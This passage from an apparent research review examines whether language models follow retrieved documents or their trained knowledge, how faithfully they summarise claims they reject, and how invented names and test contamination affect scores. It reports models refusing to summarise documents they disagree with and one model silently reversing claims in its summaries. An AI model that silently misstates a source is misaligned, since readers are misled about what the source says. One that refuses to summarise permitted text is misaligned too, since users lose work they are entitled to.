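Whether fidelity or factuality matters more depends on the task. In the first three tests above, the prompt did not always make clear which source the model should use, so a high rate of following the document is not necessarily good or bad.

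Jeripity Venkata repeated 100 of the questions with explicit instructions. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the document's answer in every reply that contained either that answer or the one the model had learned. When the models were told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document in 6% of such replies, Claude in 8%, Gemini in 12%, Llama in 51% and DeepSeek in 71%. Changing the instruction had a larger effect than any other change in the study. Popularity still mattered under the second instruction, with Claude following 11.8% of the false statements about obscure subjects and none of those about popular ones.

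Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, used longer passages and found that instructions were less effective. They asked each model the same question in several wordings and kept only the questions it answered consistently. They then gave it a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model answered that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction would be that Mars's gravity made them, and an implausible one would be that a dance party did.

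The right behaviour differed between the tasks:

- When copying out the sentence that answers a question, the model needs no opinion about whether it is true.
- When answering only from the passage, it should follow the passage even if the passage is absurd.
- When answering from its own knowledge, it should ignore the passage.
- When combining the two sources, it should report both answers and explain the disagreement.

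Contradictions had little effect on copying but lowered accuracy on every other task. GPT-5.2 sometimes followed the passage when it should have used its own knowledge, and sometimes did the reverse, which is a failure of fidelity. On questions that it should have answered from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. On questions that it should have answered only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones, the largest such gap of any model in the study.

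GPT-5.2's failures on passage-only questions seem to contradict the perfect scores in Jeripity Venkata's test, but an invented film director is a far more believable claim than a dance party on Phobos. The datasets also differ. Sun and colleagues used questions for which the original sources gave at least two acceptable answers, so some of the plausible "contradictions" were defensible alternatives. A model that abandons its first answer to such a question is less likely to end up wrong than one that abandons a settled fact.

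Outside such tests, users often want the truth and can't tell in advance whether a document is reliable. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, mention a search engine that in 2024 advised people to put glue in pizza sauce, following a joke on a web forum. The answer was faithful to its source. They show that no fixed rule can be best everywhere. If π is the share of documents that are right, a rule's expected score is

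S(π) = π × S(right documents) + (1 − π) × S(wrong documents).

The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With one Qwen model, methods that followed the document scored roughly +70 when it was right and −70 when it was wrong. Without documents, the model answered 43.4% of the questions correctly and 44.6% incorrectly, scoring −1.2. Following the document would therefore score about +56 if 90% of documents were right and −42 if only 20% were. It would be more factual than relying on memory once about half of the documents were right, though this calculation doesn't measure fidelity.

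A model can follow a document and also tell the user that it conflicts with what the model has learned. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested how often five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, do this. They wrote false documents about psychology, economics and health, using only questions that every model could answer correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. On multiple-choice questions, the models usually adopted the false answer. Across all the tests, only about a third of the replies mentioned a conflict.

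In more realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from the document, the models nearly always objected to the least plausible documents. They objected to only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, whose errors a reader is also least likely to notice. The models themselves rated the documents' plausibility, so experts might rank them differently.

### Summaries of claims that models reject

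Facts about film directors and capital cities are uncontroversial, but Zahraei, Singh and colleagues tested claims that models might be less likely to repeat in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026). They wrote 940 pairs of documents in the style of institutional research reports, with an average length of 264 words. The documents in each pair were identical except for their main claim. For example, one might report that infants should sleep on their backs, and the other that they should sleep on their stomachs.

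The researchers asked for a one-sentence summary of each document and computed

FaithGap = % faithful when the model agrees with the claim − % faithful when it disagrees.

A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. The model, style and length were the same for both versions of a document, so the gap in faithfulness between them measures the effect of the claim itself. The gap was positive for all 22 model versions tested, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. It was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which summarised 99.0% of the agreeable documents faithfully but only 66.7% of the others.

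When Jeripity Venkata showed the same Claude model false statements without reminding it of its own answer, the model followed 99.1% of them. Evidently, a model that follows a document about a film may not follow one about vaccines.

The size of the gap depended on the kind of claim. The table gives averages for 19 open models in two versions of the test. In one, the model answered a question about the document's conclusion, and in the other, it judged whether the document supported a claim.

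| Kind of claim | Gap when answering a question | Gap when judging support |
|---|---|---|
| Health and scientific misinformation, social prejudice | 30.6 points | 33.0 points |
| Plain facts and mathematics | 9.5 points | 13.2 points |
| Political, moral and open scientific questions | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |

A refusal is unhelpful, but it doesn't mislead the user, who can see it. Claude refused to summarise 46.6% of the misinformation and prejudice documents that it disagreed with, and reversed the claim in only 1.3%. Those refusals make up more than half of its failures on all the documents that opposed its views. But Tulu 3 70B, an open model, reversed the claim without comment in 46.9% of its summaries of the same documents, so someone who read only the summary would believe that the document said the opposite of what it did.

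The study's definition of a faithful summary is also strict. A summary fails if it changes "confirmed" to "claims" or adds "according to the document", although careful editors often make the same changes. This strictness matters most in a further test on 328 real posts containing health misinformation. When asked for a plain summary, seven models failed on 37% to 46% of the posts, mostly because of cautious wording of this kind.

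### Familiarity or trained preference?

Developers first train a chat model on a large body of text, then on examples of good replies, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Many then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows the model pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Zahraei and colleagues measured the gap after each of these stages in open models whose intermediate versions are public.

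| Model | Gap after supervised fine-tuning | Gap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |

DPO trains a model on comparisons between replies and probably teaches it few new facts, so these increases probably come from a change in how the model uses facts it already had rather than from new knowledge. On misinformation and prejudice, Tulu 3 70B's rate of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3% between the two stages, while silent reversals rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. When the researchers rebuilt the training pairs so that faithful summaries of disagreeable documents were the preferred replies, then repeated DPO, one model's gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

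Safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests and avoid spreading misinformation, does not explain most of the overall gap. Zahraei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the examples that another language model had classified as safety-related. This made the model much less safe by standard tests, but the overall gap after DPO fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Fidelity improved by 7.5 points on misinformation and prejudice but got slightly worse on facts and mathematics. The researchers call safety training a primary driver on sensitive topics, though their figures support it only as one cause there. The rest of the gap may instead arise because ordinary preference data rewards correct answers so consistently that models correct a document even when the user asked only what it contains.

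Knowledge must still matter, because a model can't correct a claim without an answer of its own. This would explain the gap on mathematics, where harm can't be the reason because repeating a wrong integral harms nobody. Zahraei and colleagues also use knowledge to explain why there is almost no gap on political and moral questions, arguing that models have no confident view on them. This is less convincing, because their examples include the claims that slavery provided enslaved people with food, shelter and protection, and that the Armenian genocide is exaggerated. Current models are thoroughly familiar with both subjects and are unlikely to be neutral about either claim.

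Training can also change which source a model follows on neutral facts, where safety is not at issue. Fouilhé and colleagues compared models before and after the later training stages, using facts such as a country's capital or a book's author. In the Qwen3 family, this training lowered the share of answers from memory by 13 points on average. In Mistral's Ministral 3 family, training to follow ordinary instructions raised that share by 21 points, while training for reasoning lowered it by 5. Two models that have learned the same fact can therefore differ in how often they follow a document that contradicts it.

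To separate the effect of a claim's sensitivity from the effect of its frequency in training data, a study would need equally sensitive claims that differ in frequency, such as myths about common and rare diseases. Zahraei and colleagues did not vary frequency, and Jeripity Venkata varied popularity only for harmless facts.

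## Do models read unfamiliar documents less accurately?

Models read unfamiliar documents less accurately in some tests, usually by a few percentage points. When researchers put invented names, dates and numbers into well-known Wikipedia passages, all nine models tested did worse on reasoning questions whose answers depended on the changes. The loss was about seven points on those questions and smaller or absent on most others. Another paired test found no loss when the models had every document they needed. Most of this evidence concerns intrinsic errors, which familiarity might help a model avoid. Questions that the document doesn't answer also test whether familiarity leads models to add information.

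### Invented documents and old quiz questions

Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024), in *REPLIQA*, hired a company whose writers invented 17,954 documents of about 1,000 words each. One reports a ransomware attack on an imaginary Greenfield University. Other workers wrote five questions for each document. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, on 3,591 of the documents. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions from 2017 that come with real Wikipedia pages. They scored each reply by recall:

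recall = words of the reference answer that appear in the reply ÷ words in the reference answer.

Every model did better on TriviaQA, but the gap varied widely. Cohere's Command R+ had about half as much recall on the invented documents as on TriviaQA, while Claude Sonnet, Llama 3 8B and Snowflake's Arctic had similar recall on both sets. Some of the models also answered the questions without seeing any document. Their TriviaQA scores hardly fell, and the GPT models' scores rose slightly, but scores on questions about the invented documents were poor.

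Monteiro and colleagues conclude that models tend to rely more on memory than on the documents they are given. That is plausible for TriviaQA, but it doesn't mean that the models read the invented documents any less accurately. Suppose a model reads a share *r* of the answers correctly from the document and can recall a share *m* of the rest. Its score is then

score = r + (1 − r) × m.

Suppose a model reads 80% of the answers correctly in both TriviaQA and a set of invented documents, and can recall 75% of the TriviaQA answers it misreads. It scores 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 95% on TriviaQA but 80% on the invented documents, where it has nothing to recall. The gap is 15 points even though the model reads both kinds of document equally well.

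The two sets also differ in ways unrelated to familiarity. TriviaQA answers are mostly short names. For the invented documents, the expected answer can be a longer phrase, such as "The ransomware attack on Greenfield University" for a question about which incident showed the role of insiders in security breaches. A model that replied "a ransomware attack" would be essentially right but would miss half of the main words. Harder questions, longer answers or worse labels could all lower recall on the invented documents. To isolate familiarity, researchers need to ask the same question about two versions of the same document.

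### Two versions of the same passage

Tighidet and colleagues did this with the 100 Wikipedia introductions and fictitious counterparts described earlier. For each introduction, Claude Opus 4.6 marked every name, date and number, wrote rules for replacing them and drafted twelve questions. Fifteen people then spent about 200 hours checking its work. Almost half of the questions and answers needed changes.

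One of the fictitious passages reports the liberation of a country called Velanthor. The original is evidently the introduction to Wikipedia's article on France.

| | Original | Fictitious copy |
|---|---|---|
| Country | France | Velanthor |
| Liberation | 1944 | 1938 |
| War during which the next republic fell | Algerian War | Telvoran Conflict |
| Current system of government | Fifth Republic | Sovereign Pact Stability Council |
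| Founder of that system | Charles de Gaulle | Tarvien Molquesp |
| Year of its formation | 1958 | 1949 |
| Years from liberation to formation | 14 | 11 |

In both versions, a model must find two dates and subtract one from the other to answer the question in the last row. The replacement rules keep dates in order, sums correct, and each number close to the real one. A program chose numbers that satisfied all the rules, and Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the names. The researchers searched Wikipedia and the web to check that the names didn't already exist.

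Each introduction comes with four kinds of question: extractive (the passage states the answer), arithmetic, temporal and inference. Each kind includes one question whose answer changes with the replacements, one whose answer stays the same and one that the passage doesn't answer. In the example, the answer to a question about the type of government would be "semi-presidential" in both versions. If someone asked who designed the flag, the right reply would be that the passage doesn't say.

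The researchers made ten fictitious copies of each introduction, for a total of 12,000 pairs of questions. They told the models to use only the document. For question *i*, the paired difference is

Δᵢ = Ŷᵢ (fictitious) − Yᵢ (original),

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and Ŷ is the average over the ten copies. If a model answers the question about France correctly but gets only seven of the ten copies right, the difference is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. Averaging these differences gives the effect of replacement. Because every question is its own control, a difficult topic or an awkward question can't create a gap just by being more common in one of the sets.

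### How much accuracy do models lose?

The last three columns show changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on the reasoning questions (arithmetic, temporal and inference). The two accuracy columns cover all twelve questions.

| Model | Accuracy, originals | Accuracy, copies | Answer changes | Answer stays the same | Answer is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | −7.8 | −1.7 | −1.9 |
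| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | −8.0 | +0.4 | −2.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | −6.6 | −1.6 | −1.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.8% | 87.7% | −7.0 | −3.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 89.1% | 86.3% | −6.5 | −4.2 | +1.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3% | 85.9% | −6.5 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | −8.1 | −3.2 | −5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | −6.6 | +1.5 | −0.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.3% | 66.4% | −7.8 | −6.0 | +4.2 |

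When the answer changed, the loss ranged from 6.5 to 8.1 points and was statistically significant for every model. The drop of "up to 15.7%" that Tighidet and colleagues report comes from one small model, OLMo 3 7B Instruct, on inference questions alone, and has a confidence interval of 6.5 to 24.8 points.

A seven-point drop in accuracy can still be a large increase in errors. The published counts imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about 3% of the changed-answer reasoning questions wrong in the originals and about 11% in the copies.

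Accuracy fell most on inference questions in eight of the nine models. But it also fell by 1.9 to 9.3 points on extractive questions, where the passage stated the new answer outright. The average loss was 5.5 points on extractive questions and 7.2 on reasoning questions. Difficulty reasoning about unfamiliar things therefore can't explain most of the gap, because accuracy falls by a similar amount when a model only has to find the answer.

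Scores fell by only about 2 points on average on questions whose answers stayed the same, and the drop was significant for just three models, even though these questions came with the same altered passages. If strange names and dates made a whole passage harder to follow, they should have affected both these questions and the ones whose answers changed. However, the two groups contain different questions, and an unchanged answer such as "semi-presidential" may be easier to guess than a particular year.

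The unanswerable questions test whether familiarity leads to extrinsic errors. For example, a model might name the designer of the French flag from its training data when the passage doesn't. Tighidet and colleagues see a hint of this effect but don't claim it is statistically significant. Six of the nine models correctly declined to answer more often for the fictitious copies on the extractive questions, but on the reasoning questions only four did better and five did worse. These results don't show that familiar subjects lead models to give unsupported answers, at least when the instructions clearly tell them to use only the document.

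The researchers also tested seven of the models on passages with 10% to 90% of the details replaced. Claude's accuracy fell from 95.7% on the originals to 91.9% with 80% replaced, then rose to 92.3% with everything replaced. Five other models had a similar dip and recovery. This may be because a half-altered passage about France makes false claims about things the model knows, which a passage about a wholly invented country does not. But the recoveries were all under one percentage point and could be due to chance.

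If familiarity causes the gap, replacing names might reduce accuracy more in passages full of very common names. For OLMo 3 7B Think, whose training data is public, the researchers counted how often each passage's names appeared in that data. The counts had no clear relationship with the gap (correlation −0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero). But all 100 topics are famous, so the test had few obscure subjects for comparison.

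### Do the models simply remember the real answers?

A model could answer the question about France without reading the passage, by recalling that 14 years separate the liberation from the Fifth Republic. To detect such recall, Tighidet and colleagues used a shortcut rate, which measures how often a wrong answer about a fictitious copy matches the real answer. A reply of 14 for Velanthor would count as a shortcut. OLMo 3 7B Instruct replied 9, which is wrong but does not count. On reasoning questions, the shortcut rate ranged from 1.0% to 3.2%, and the researchers conclude that direct recall is not the main way models fail.

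The rate is an average over questions, and a question that a model never gets wrong counts as zero, so the rate can be much lower than the share of wrong answers that repeat the real answer. For Claude, the published figures are compatible with a share from about 2% to 19%, so most of its wrong answers were something other than the real answer.

A low shortcut rate on the copies is weak evidence about recall on the originals. The passage about Velanthor contains nothing that would prompt a model to recall 1944 or 1958, so the model has no reason to answer 14. But the same model might use what it knows to avoid mistakes in the passage about France. In the formula above, *r* would be Claude's accuracy on the changed-answer questions in the copies, which is about 89%. To reach 97% on the originals without reading them more accurately, Claude would need to recall the answers to about 72% of the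 questions it would otherwise get wrong, which is possible because the topics are famous.

A further test counts against the simplest form of this explanation. It kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates, so a model that misread the passage could still recall the real answer, which would now be wrong. If such recall explained the whole gap, a large majority of Claude's mistakes should have matched the real answers. Its shortcut rate, the rate at which it gave those answers, was only 2.8%, which could account for at most about 28% of its mistakes. The rates for the three other models tested were between 2.0% and 3.2%.

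Recall could still help indirectly. Recent models usually follow a document that contradicts what they learned in training when it is their only source, so they may discard a recalled answer that doesn't fit the passage. If a recalled answer does fit, it could help the model choose between two possible readings. This would raise scores on the originals without producing many wrong answers that match the real ones.

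### Stories with new names

Renaming also lowers accuracy on well-known fiction, though by widely varying amounts. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on scenes from *Empresses in the Palace*, a Chinese television drama about an emperor's consorts. The models had to work out what speakers really meant, what listeners concluded or whether a polite remark was sincere. In one scene, a consort warmly congratulates a newly pregnant rival on her luck. Everyone present knows the emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the compliment implies the child isn't his.

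The researchers replaced the characters' names throughout 508 multiple-choice questions while keeping their ranks, relationships and dialogue. They used two different sets of new names.

| Model | Original names | New names, set A | New names, set B | Average change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67.9% | 58.1% | 58.3% | −9.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.8% | 56.7% | 59.8% | −3.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.5% | 52.4% | 53.0% | −3.8 |
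| Qwen3-8B | 36.2% | 32.1% | 32.9% | −3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on the drama | 63.4% | 64.2% | 64.0% | +0.7 |

DeepSeek's two scores with new names are about three points apart, a gap nearly as large as its average loss. The choice of names can therefore matter almost as much as whether they are familiar. Qwen3.8-Max lost nearly ten points with both sets, which is harder to attribute to the choice of names. The last row shows a small model after training on 338 worked examples from the drama and a further round of practice with automatic scoring. That training used the original names, but the model did just as well without them, so exposure to a text doesn't have to make a model dependent on its names.

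These losses don't necessarily mean that the models misread the scene. Someone who knows the drama can use a character's history to interpret an ambiguous compliment, and renaming the characters hides that history. An interpretation that depends on earlier episodes also has less support in the scene itself, so a more accurate answer may not be more faithful to the scene.

In *WHODUNIT*, Gupta (2025) asked three older OpenAI models to name the culprit in public-domain mysteries such as Arthur Conan Doyle's "A Case of Identity". The models had probably seen the stories and their solutions in training. Gupta swapped all the characters' names in one version and replaced them with names from Harry Potter, Hollywood or Bollywood in others. The models were most accurate with the original names and clearly less accurate with the swapped ones.

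The results for famous names are less clear. According to the abstract, accuracy fell particularly with widely recognised names, but in the detailed analysis it was higher with famous names than with swapped ones. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that renaming can reduce accuracy, but not that famous names help or harm more than ordinary ones.

New names may not hide a well-known story. In *Beyond Math*, Jiang and Ferraro (2026) gave three models passages from well-known novels, films and television series and asked them to identify the source of each. GPT-4o identified 98% of the passages with the original names, 56% with other names from the same culture, and 40% with names from a different culture, such as Jie Zhang for Sheldon. Renaming thus reduces a story's familiarity without eliminating it, so tests that use renamed stories may underestimate the effect of removing familiarity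 altogether.

### News that never happened

Another way to prevent recall is to invent events. For *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 15 series of ten news events and write 1,800 articles about them. After each event, GPT-4o proposed several incompatible continuations, and a random draw decided which one happened. This made the model less likely to retell a real story under new names.

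In one series of articles, the blogger Selvia Renek publishes an exposé. A later article reports that Renek doubts whether a new certification programme will be robust enough. A two-step question asks what the author of the exposé questioned about the programme. Answering it requires both articles. A reader with only the later one can't know that Renek wrote the exposé, so the right choice is "unanswerable".

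The models chose from seven options, one of which was always "unanswerable". The table shows how often two of the models were right. GPT-4 Turbo answered only a sample of 499 questions.

| Question | Qwen2.5 32B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step, all information present | 79.4% | 88% |
| Time between events, all information present | 67.3% | 84% |
| Two-step, information missing | 41.7% | 25.3% |
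| Time between events, information missing | 62.1% | 58% |
| Question contradicts the articles | 38.6% | 15% |
| Question asks for a detail never reported | 26.7% | 15% |

Both models are old, so the percentages don't describe current systems, but the pattern is still informative. The models usually found the answer when the articles contained it, even though the events couldn't have been in their training data. They were much worse at identifying when the articles didn't justify an answer. On two-step questions that lacked only the connecting fact, such as Renek's authorship, most mistakes were answers given as if nothing were missing.

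Some answers in NeoQA go beyond what the articles support, but topical familiarity can't be the cause because the news is fictional. It would therefore be wrong to blame stored knowledge for every unsupported statement about a familiar subject. But NeoQA has no matching set of real news, so it can't show whether familiarity would make the problem worse or better.

Models can also sometimes guess the answers to questions about invented events. With four options and no articles, GPT-4 Turbo answered 53.6% of a sample of two-step questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. It scored only 24.4% on questions about time spans. Glockner and colleagues found no obvious clues in the questions and suspect that text written by a language model is easier for a similar model to predict. Some of the correct answers in the top row of the table may therefore come from good guesses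 rather than accurate reading.

### Are invented names and numbers harder in themselves?

"Tarvien Molquesp" is less familiar than "Charles de Gaulle", but it is also an odd string of letters that a model probably has to process in more pieces, and it might be harder to track through a passage or reproduce correctly. Models could therefore do worse on the altered copies even if knowledge of France gave them no help on the originals. A replacement number could also make a calculation harder by turning a round figure into an awkward one.

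People don't seem to find renamed texts much harder. When Jiang and Ferraro gave people story questions with the original and replacement names, accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points, while the models' accuracy on the story tasks fell by as much as 45%. But the replacements were ordinary names from another culture, not invented ones, and a name that is easy for people may still be hard for a model to process.

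Tighidet and colleagues changed names and numbers separately to compare their effects. On questions whose answers stayed the same, new names alone lowered OLMo 3 7B Instruct's score by 3.8 points, while new numbers and dates made almost no difference. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B's score fell by 4.5 points with new numbers and dates but by only 1.7 points with new names, a drop that could be due to chance.

New names don't seem to be Claude's main difficulty on the changed-answer reasoning questions. Claude gave 307 wrong answers out of 3,000 when only the numbers and dates were new, and 325 when the names were new too. If the new names had caused most of the errors, keeping the real ones should have helped far more. But the comparison isn't conclusive, because combining real names with false dates creates knowledge conflicts, which may cause errors of their own.

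Harder arithmetic probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the new numbers are close to the old ones and most models lost less accuracy on arithmetic questions than on inference questions. Faulty answer keys might explain a little of it. A program calculates the right answer for each copy, so an error in its formula could cause a correct reply to be marked wrong in the copies but not in the original. An audit found problems in about 1.4% of the questions, which the researchers corrected before release.

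In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that invented names need not make reading harder. They took facts about real people, places and organisations from the public database Wikidata and had a language model write articles from them. Each article has two versions, with the same sentences but different names and dates. The science-fiction writer Robert Silverberg, born in Brooklyn in 1935, becomes Yardley Raleth Quor, born in Myrthwood in 1974. Six models answered 1,200 questions that required combining facts from two to four articles, such as what year the screenwriter of a certain *Star Trek* episode was nominated for an award.

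Without the articles, the models scored about 20 out of 100 on the real versions of the questions and almost zero on the invented ones. When they were given ten articles, including all the relevant ones and some irrelevant ones, they did at least as well on the invented versions as on the real ones. Gu and colleagues suggest that stored knowledge interfered with reading the real articles. When the models had to rely on a search program to find the articles, they still scored higher on the real versions, mainly because the program found fewer of the relevant articles for the invented versions.

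This result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that models read unfamiliar documents less accurately. The disagreement with Tighidet and colleagues could come partly from the different questions, and the source of the familiar text may also matter. Gu and colleagues had both versions of each article newly written, so their real versions describe familiar subjects in unfamiliar wording. Tighidet and colleagues started from Wikipedia introductions, which the models had probably seen many times in training. Replacing the details in them reduces both topical familiarity and training-data overlap, so either could explain the loss of about seven points.

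## What changes when the text itself was in the training data?

A model can score far higher on a text if its training data contained both the text and the desired output, but scores usually change little if the data contained only the text. Most of this evidence comes from tests that compare an output with a reference answer, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean higher fidelity. In older summarisation models, training summaries that repeated the same facts even led to errors in summaries of new articles.

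### A controlled test with translations

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens and measured the effect of adding test material to the training data. The material came from the 2023 edition of WMT, an annual translation competition. The researchers first dropped the roughly 10% of test examples that already appeared largely word for word in the training data.

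Training a new model from scratch for every condition would have cost too much, so they used a branching design:

1. They trained one clean model of each size and saved copies of it along the way.
2. They took a saved copy, for example from 90% of the way through training, and resumed training from there.
3. In this branch, they replaced a few of the ordinary training examples with test examples and kept everything else the same.
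4. At the end, they compared the branch with the clean model.

This more than halved the computing required and meant that the two models differed in little except the test examples. The researchers ran 42 such conditions for each model size, varying when the examples appeared, how many copies there were and what they contained.

| Form | What the training data included |
|---|---|
| Original only | Diego Cocca wird neuer Nationaltrainer von Mexiko |
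| Translation only | Diego Cocca will become the new national team trainer for Mexico |
| Both | The two sentences together, labelled "German" and "English" as in the test |

The main measure was BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where pₙ is the share of the translation's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and B is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference. Suppose a model translates the headline as "Diego Cocca will be the new national team coach for Mexico." The four shares are 9/11, 6/10, 3/9 and 1/8, so BLEU is about 38. (Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set.) The translation is at least as good as the reference, but only an exact copy of the reference would score 100. A model that had memorised the reference could therefore gain 62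 points on this sentence without translating it any more faithfully.

The table shows the average change in BLEU across 13 language pairs, calculated from the published scores. In these conditions, the test examples appeared 90% of the way through training.

| Copies of each example | Both, 1 billion parameters | Both, 8 billion | Original only, 8 billion | Translation only, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
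| 1 | +1.1 | +2.0 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 10 | +3.4 | +8.0 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| 100 | +5.2 | +14.6 | −0.3 | +1.1 |

Seeing both sides raised scores by up to 30 points for the larger model and about 9 for the smaller one. The larger model's average gain was 2.5 times the smaller one's, although Kocyigit and colleagues caution that this trend may not continue beyond 8 billion parameters. Seeing only one side had small effects, raising scores in some languages and lowering them in others.

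Some of the gain could have been a real improvement, because good translations are also good training material. The researchers therefore tested the models on WMT 2024 as well, which they had not added to the training data. They compared the gains on the two tests:

inflation = gain on the 2023 test − gain on the 2024 test.

Training on 100 copies of the 2023 test late in the run raised the larger model's English-to-German score on that test from 31.0 to 47.6, but its score on the 2024 test rose only from 24.0 to 26.1. About 14.5 points of the 16.6-point gain were therefore inflation. Inflation averaged 26 points in the most extreme condition and was negligible when the model was trained on only one side of the translation pairs.

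### Timing, wording and language

Models partly lose what they memorise early in training. When the larger model was trained on 100 copies of the German-to-English test 30% of the way through training, its score jumped to about 70, then fell to about 40 over the next 100,000 steps. The clean model finished at 33.6. Late exposure caused a smaller jump but a higher final score. Spreading the copies throughout training usually had the largest lasting effect, and it is the most realistic case because developers normally shuffle their training data.

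*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) describes models that lost their advantage on contaminated tests after further training on ordinary text, then regained it after fine-tuning on mathematics or coding. A model that seems to have forgotten a text may therefore still retain something from it.

How much a model gains also depends on how closely the test resembles its training data. Kocyigit and colleagues found that including an original and its translation separately had less effect than including them as a labelled pair, but more than including the translation alone. Separate files are a common way to store such tests online. In *Gaperon* (2025), developers deliberately trained an 8-billion-parameter model on benchmark questions. This helped less than they had expected, and performance collapsed when the prompt format changed slightly.

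In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 344 million parameters on copies of a mathematics test. The resulting gains similarly vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. The models had evidently memorised particular solutions rather than learned how to solve the problems.

Memorising a translation also requires some knowledge of the language. Kocyigit and colleagues added tests in Yoruba, Wolof and Achinese to training data that otherwise excluded those languages. Even 100 copies of the tests had almost no effect. For Yoruba to English, the larger model scored 1.4 without the copies and 1.3 with them.

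### Does a memorised translation replace the one in front of the model?

If a source text differs from the version that a model memorised, repeating the old translation is an intrinsic error. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of recall in Bloomz, an open model trained on FLORES, a test set with the same sentences in about 200 languages. Bloomz scored 40 to 90 BLEU when translating FLORES into languages such as Tamil, but its English-to-Tamil score on other texts was close to zero.

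Recall didn't depend on the exact wording of the source. The researchers replaced the Vietnamese sentences with versions that another model had translated from Portuguese. These shared little wording with the originals (a BLEU score of 31), yet Bloomz's Tamil translations scored 79. Paraphrases closer to the original wording (63) led to a lower score of 62. Both replacements meant roughly the same as the originals, so a memorised translation could still be faithful to them.

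Changing the names in the source is a stricter test because it makes the memorised translation wrong. When Tan and colleagues replaced every name, Bloomz's scores fell by 10 to 20 points. But they still compared its output with the old references, so even a perfect translation of the new sentence would have lost points. Llama 3.1 8B, which had no known training on FLORES, lost about 10 points. The researchers conclude that Bloomz often still recalled the memorised text, but they did not count how often it used an old name.

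Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivar*, tested whether models translating altered sentences reproduce words from the original reference translations. They adapted 200 FLORES sentences to each of 27 combinations of language and place, changing names and other local details, and produced new reference translations. They then had 32 open models translate the adapted sentences into English. Only about 1% of the words that were in the old references but not the new ones appeared in the models' translations. The models therefore rarely replaced the new details with memorised ones.

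Aya Expanse 8B and Seed-X-PPO 7B still did much worse on the new sentences, losing 8.9 and 9.7 BLEU points, while most other models changed by less than two. In a manual check of Chinese sentences about China, Seed-X made 21 errors, as many as Qwen3.5 9B, although Seed-X's BLEU score was 4.6 points higher. Chen and colleagues suggest that Seed-X may have adapted to the style or sentence structure of FLORES, which would raise its BLEU score without making its translations more accurate.

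Contamination can raise BLEU while making translations worse. Tan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on FLORES translations between English and ten other languages until it had memorised many of them. BLEU then rose for most language pairs the model had not been trained on, such as German to French, by up to 16 points. But scores on COMET, a metric that compares meaning, fell for nearly every pair. The researchers think the model recalled some sentences very well and became worse at translating the rest.

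The gains on new language pairs also help explain why training on only a translation had so little effect in the experiment by Kocyigit and colleagues. Llama had been trained on the French sentences as answers to requests to translate from English, though not from German. A model may need to learn that a sentence answers some request before it can recall the sentence usefully.

### Seeing an article or seeing its summary

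*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) distinguished between a test's inputs and its answers when searching a large collection of web text for test material. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this difference on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles by training a small GPT-2 model from scratch on three versions of the training data.

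| Test material in the training data | ROUGE-1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 0.60 |
| Articles | 26.8 | 0.67 |
| Articles and reference summaries | 28.8 | 0.75 |

ROUGE-1 counts words shared with the reference summary. Consistency is an automatic estimate, from 0 to 1, of how well the article supports the summary, so it comes closer than ROUGE-1 to measuring fidelity. Each figure is the average of three training runs. When the model had seen only the articles in training, consistency varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.12) that the apparent gain could be due to chance. The gain from seeing the summaries as well was more reliable.

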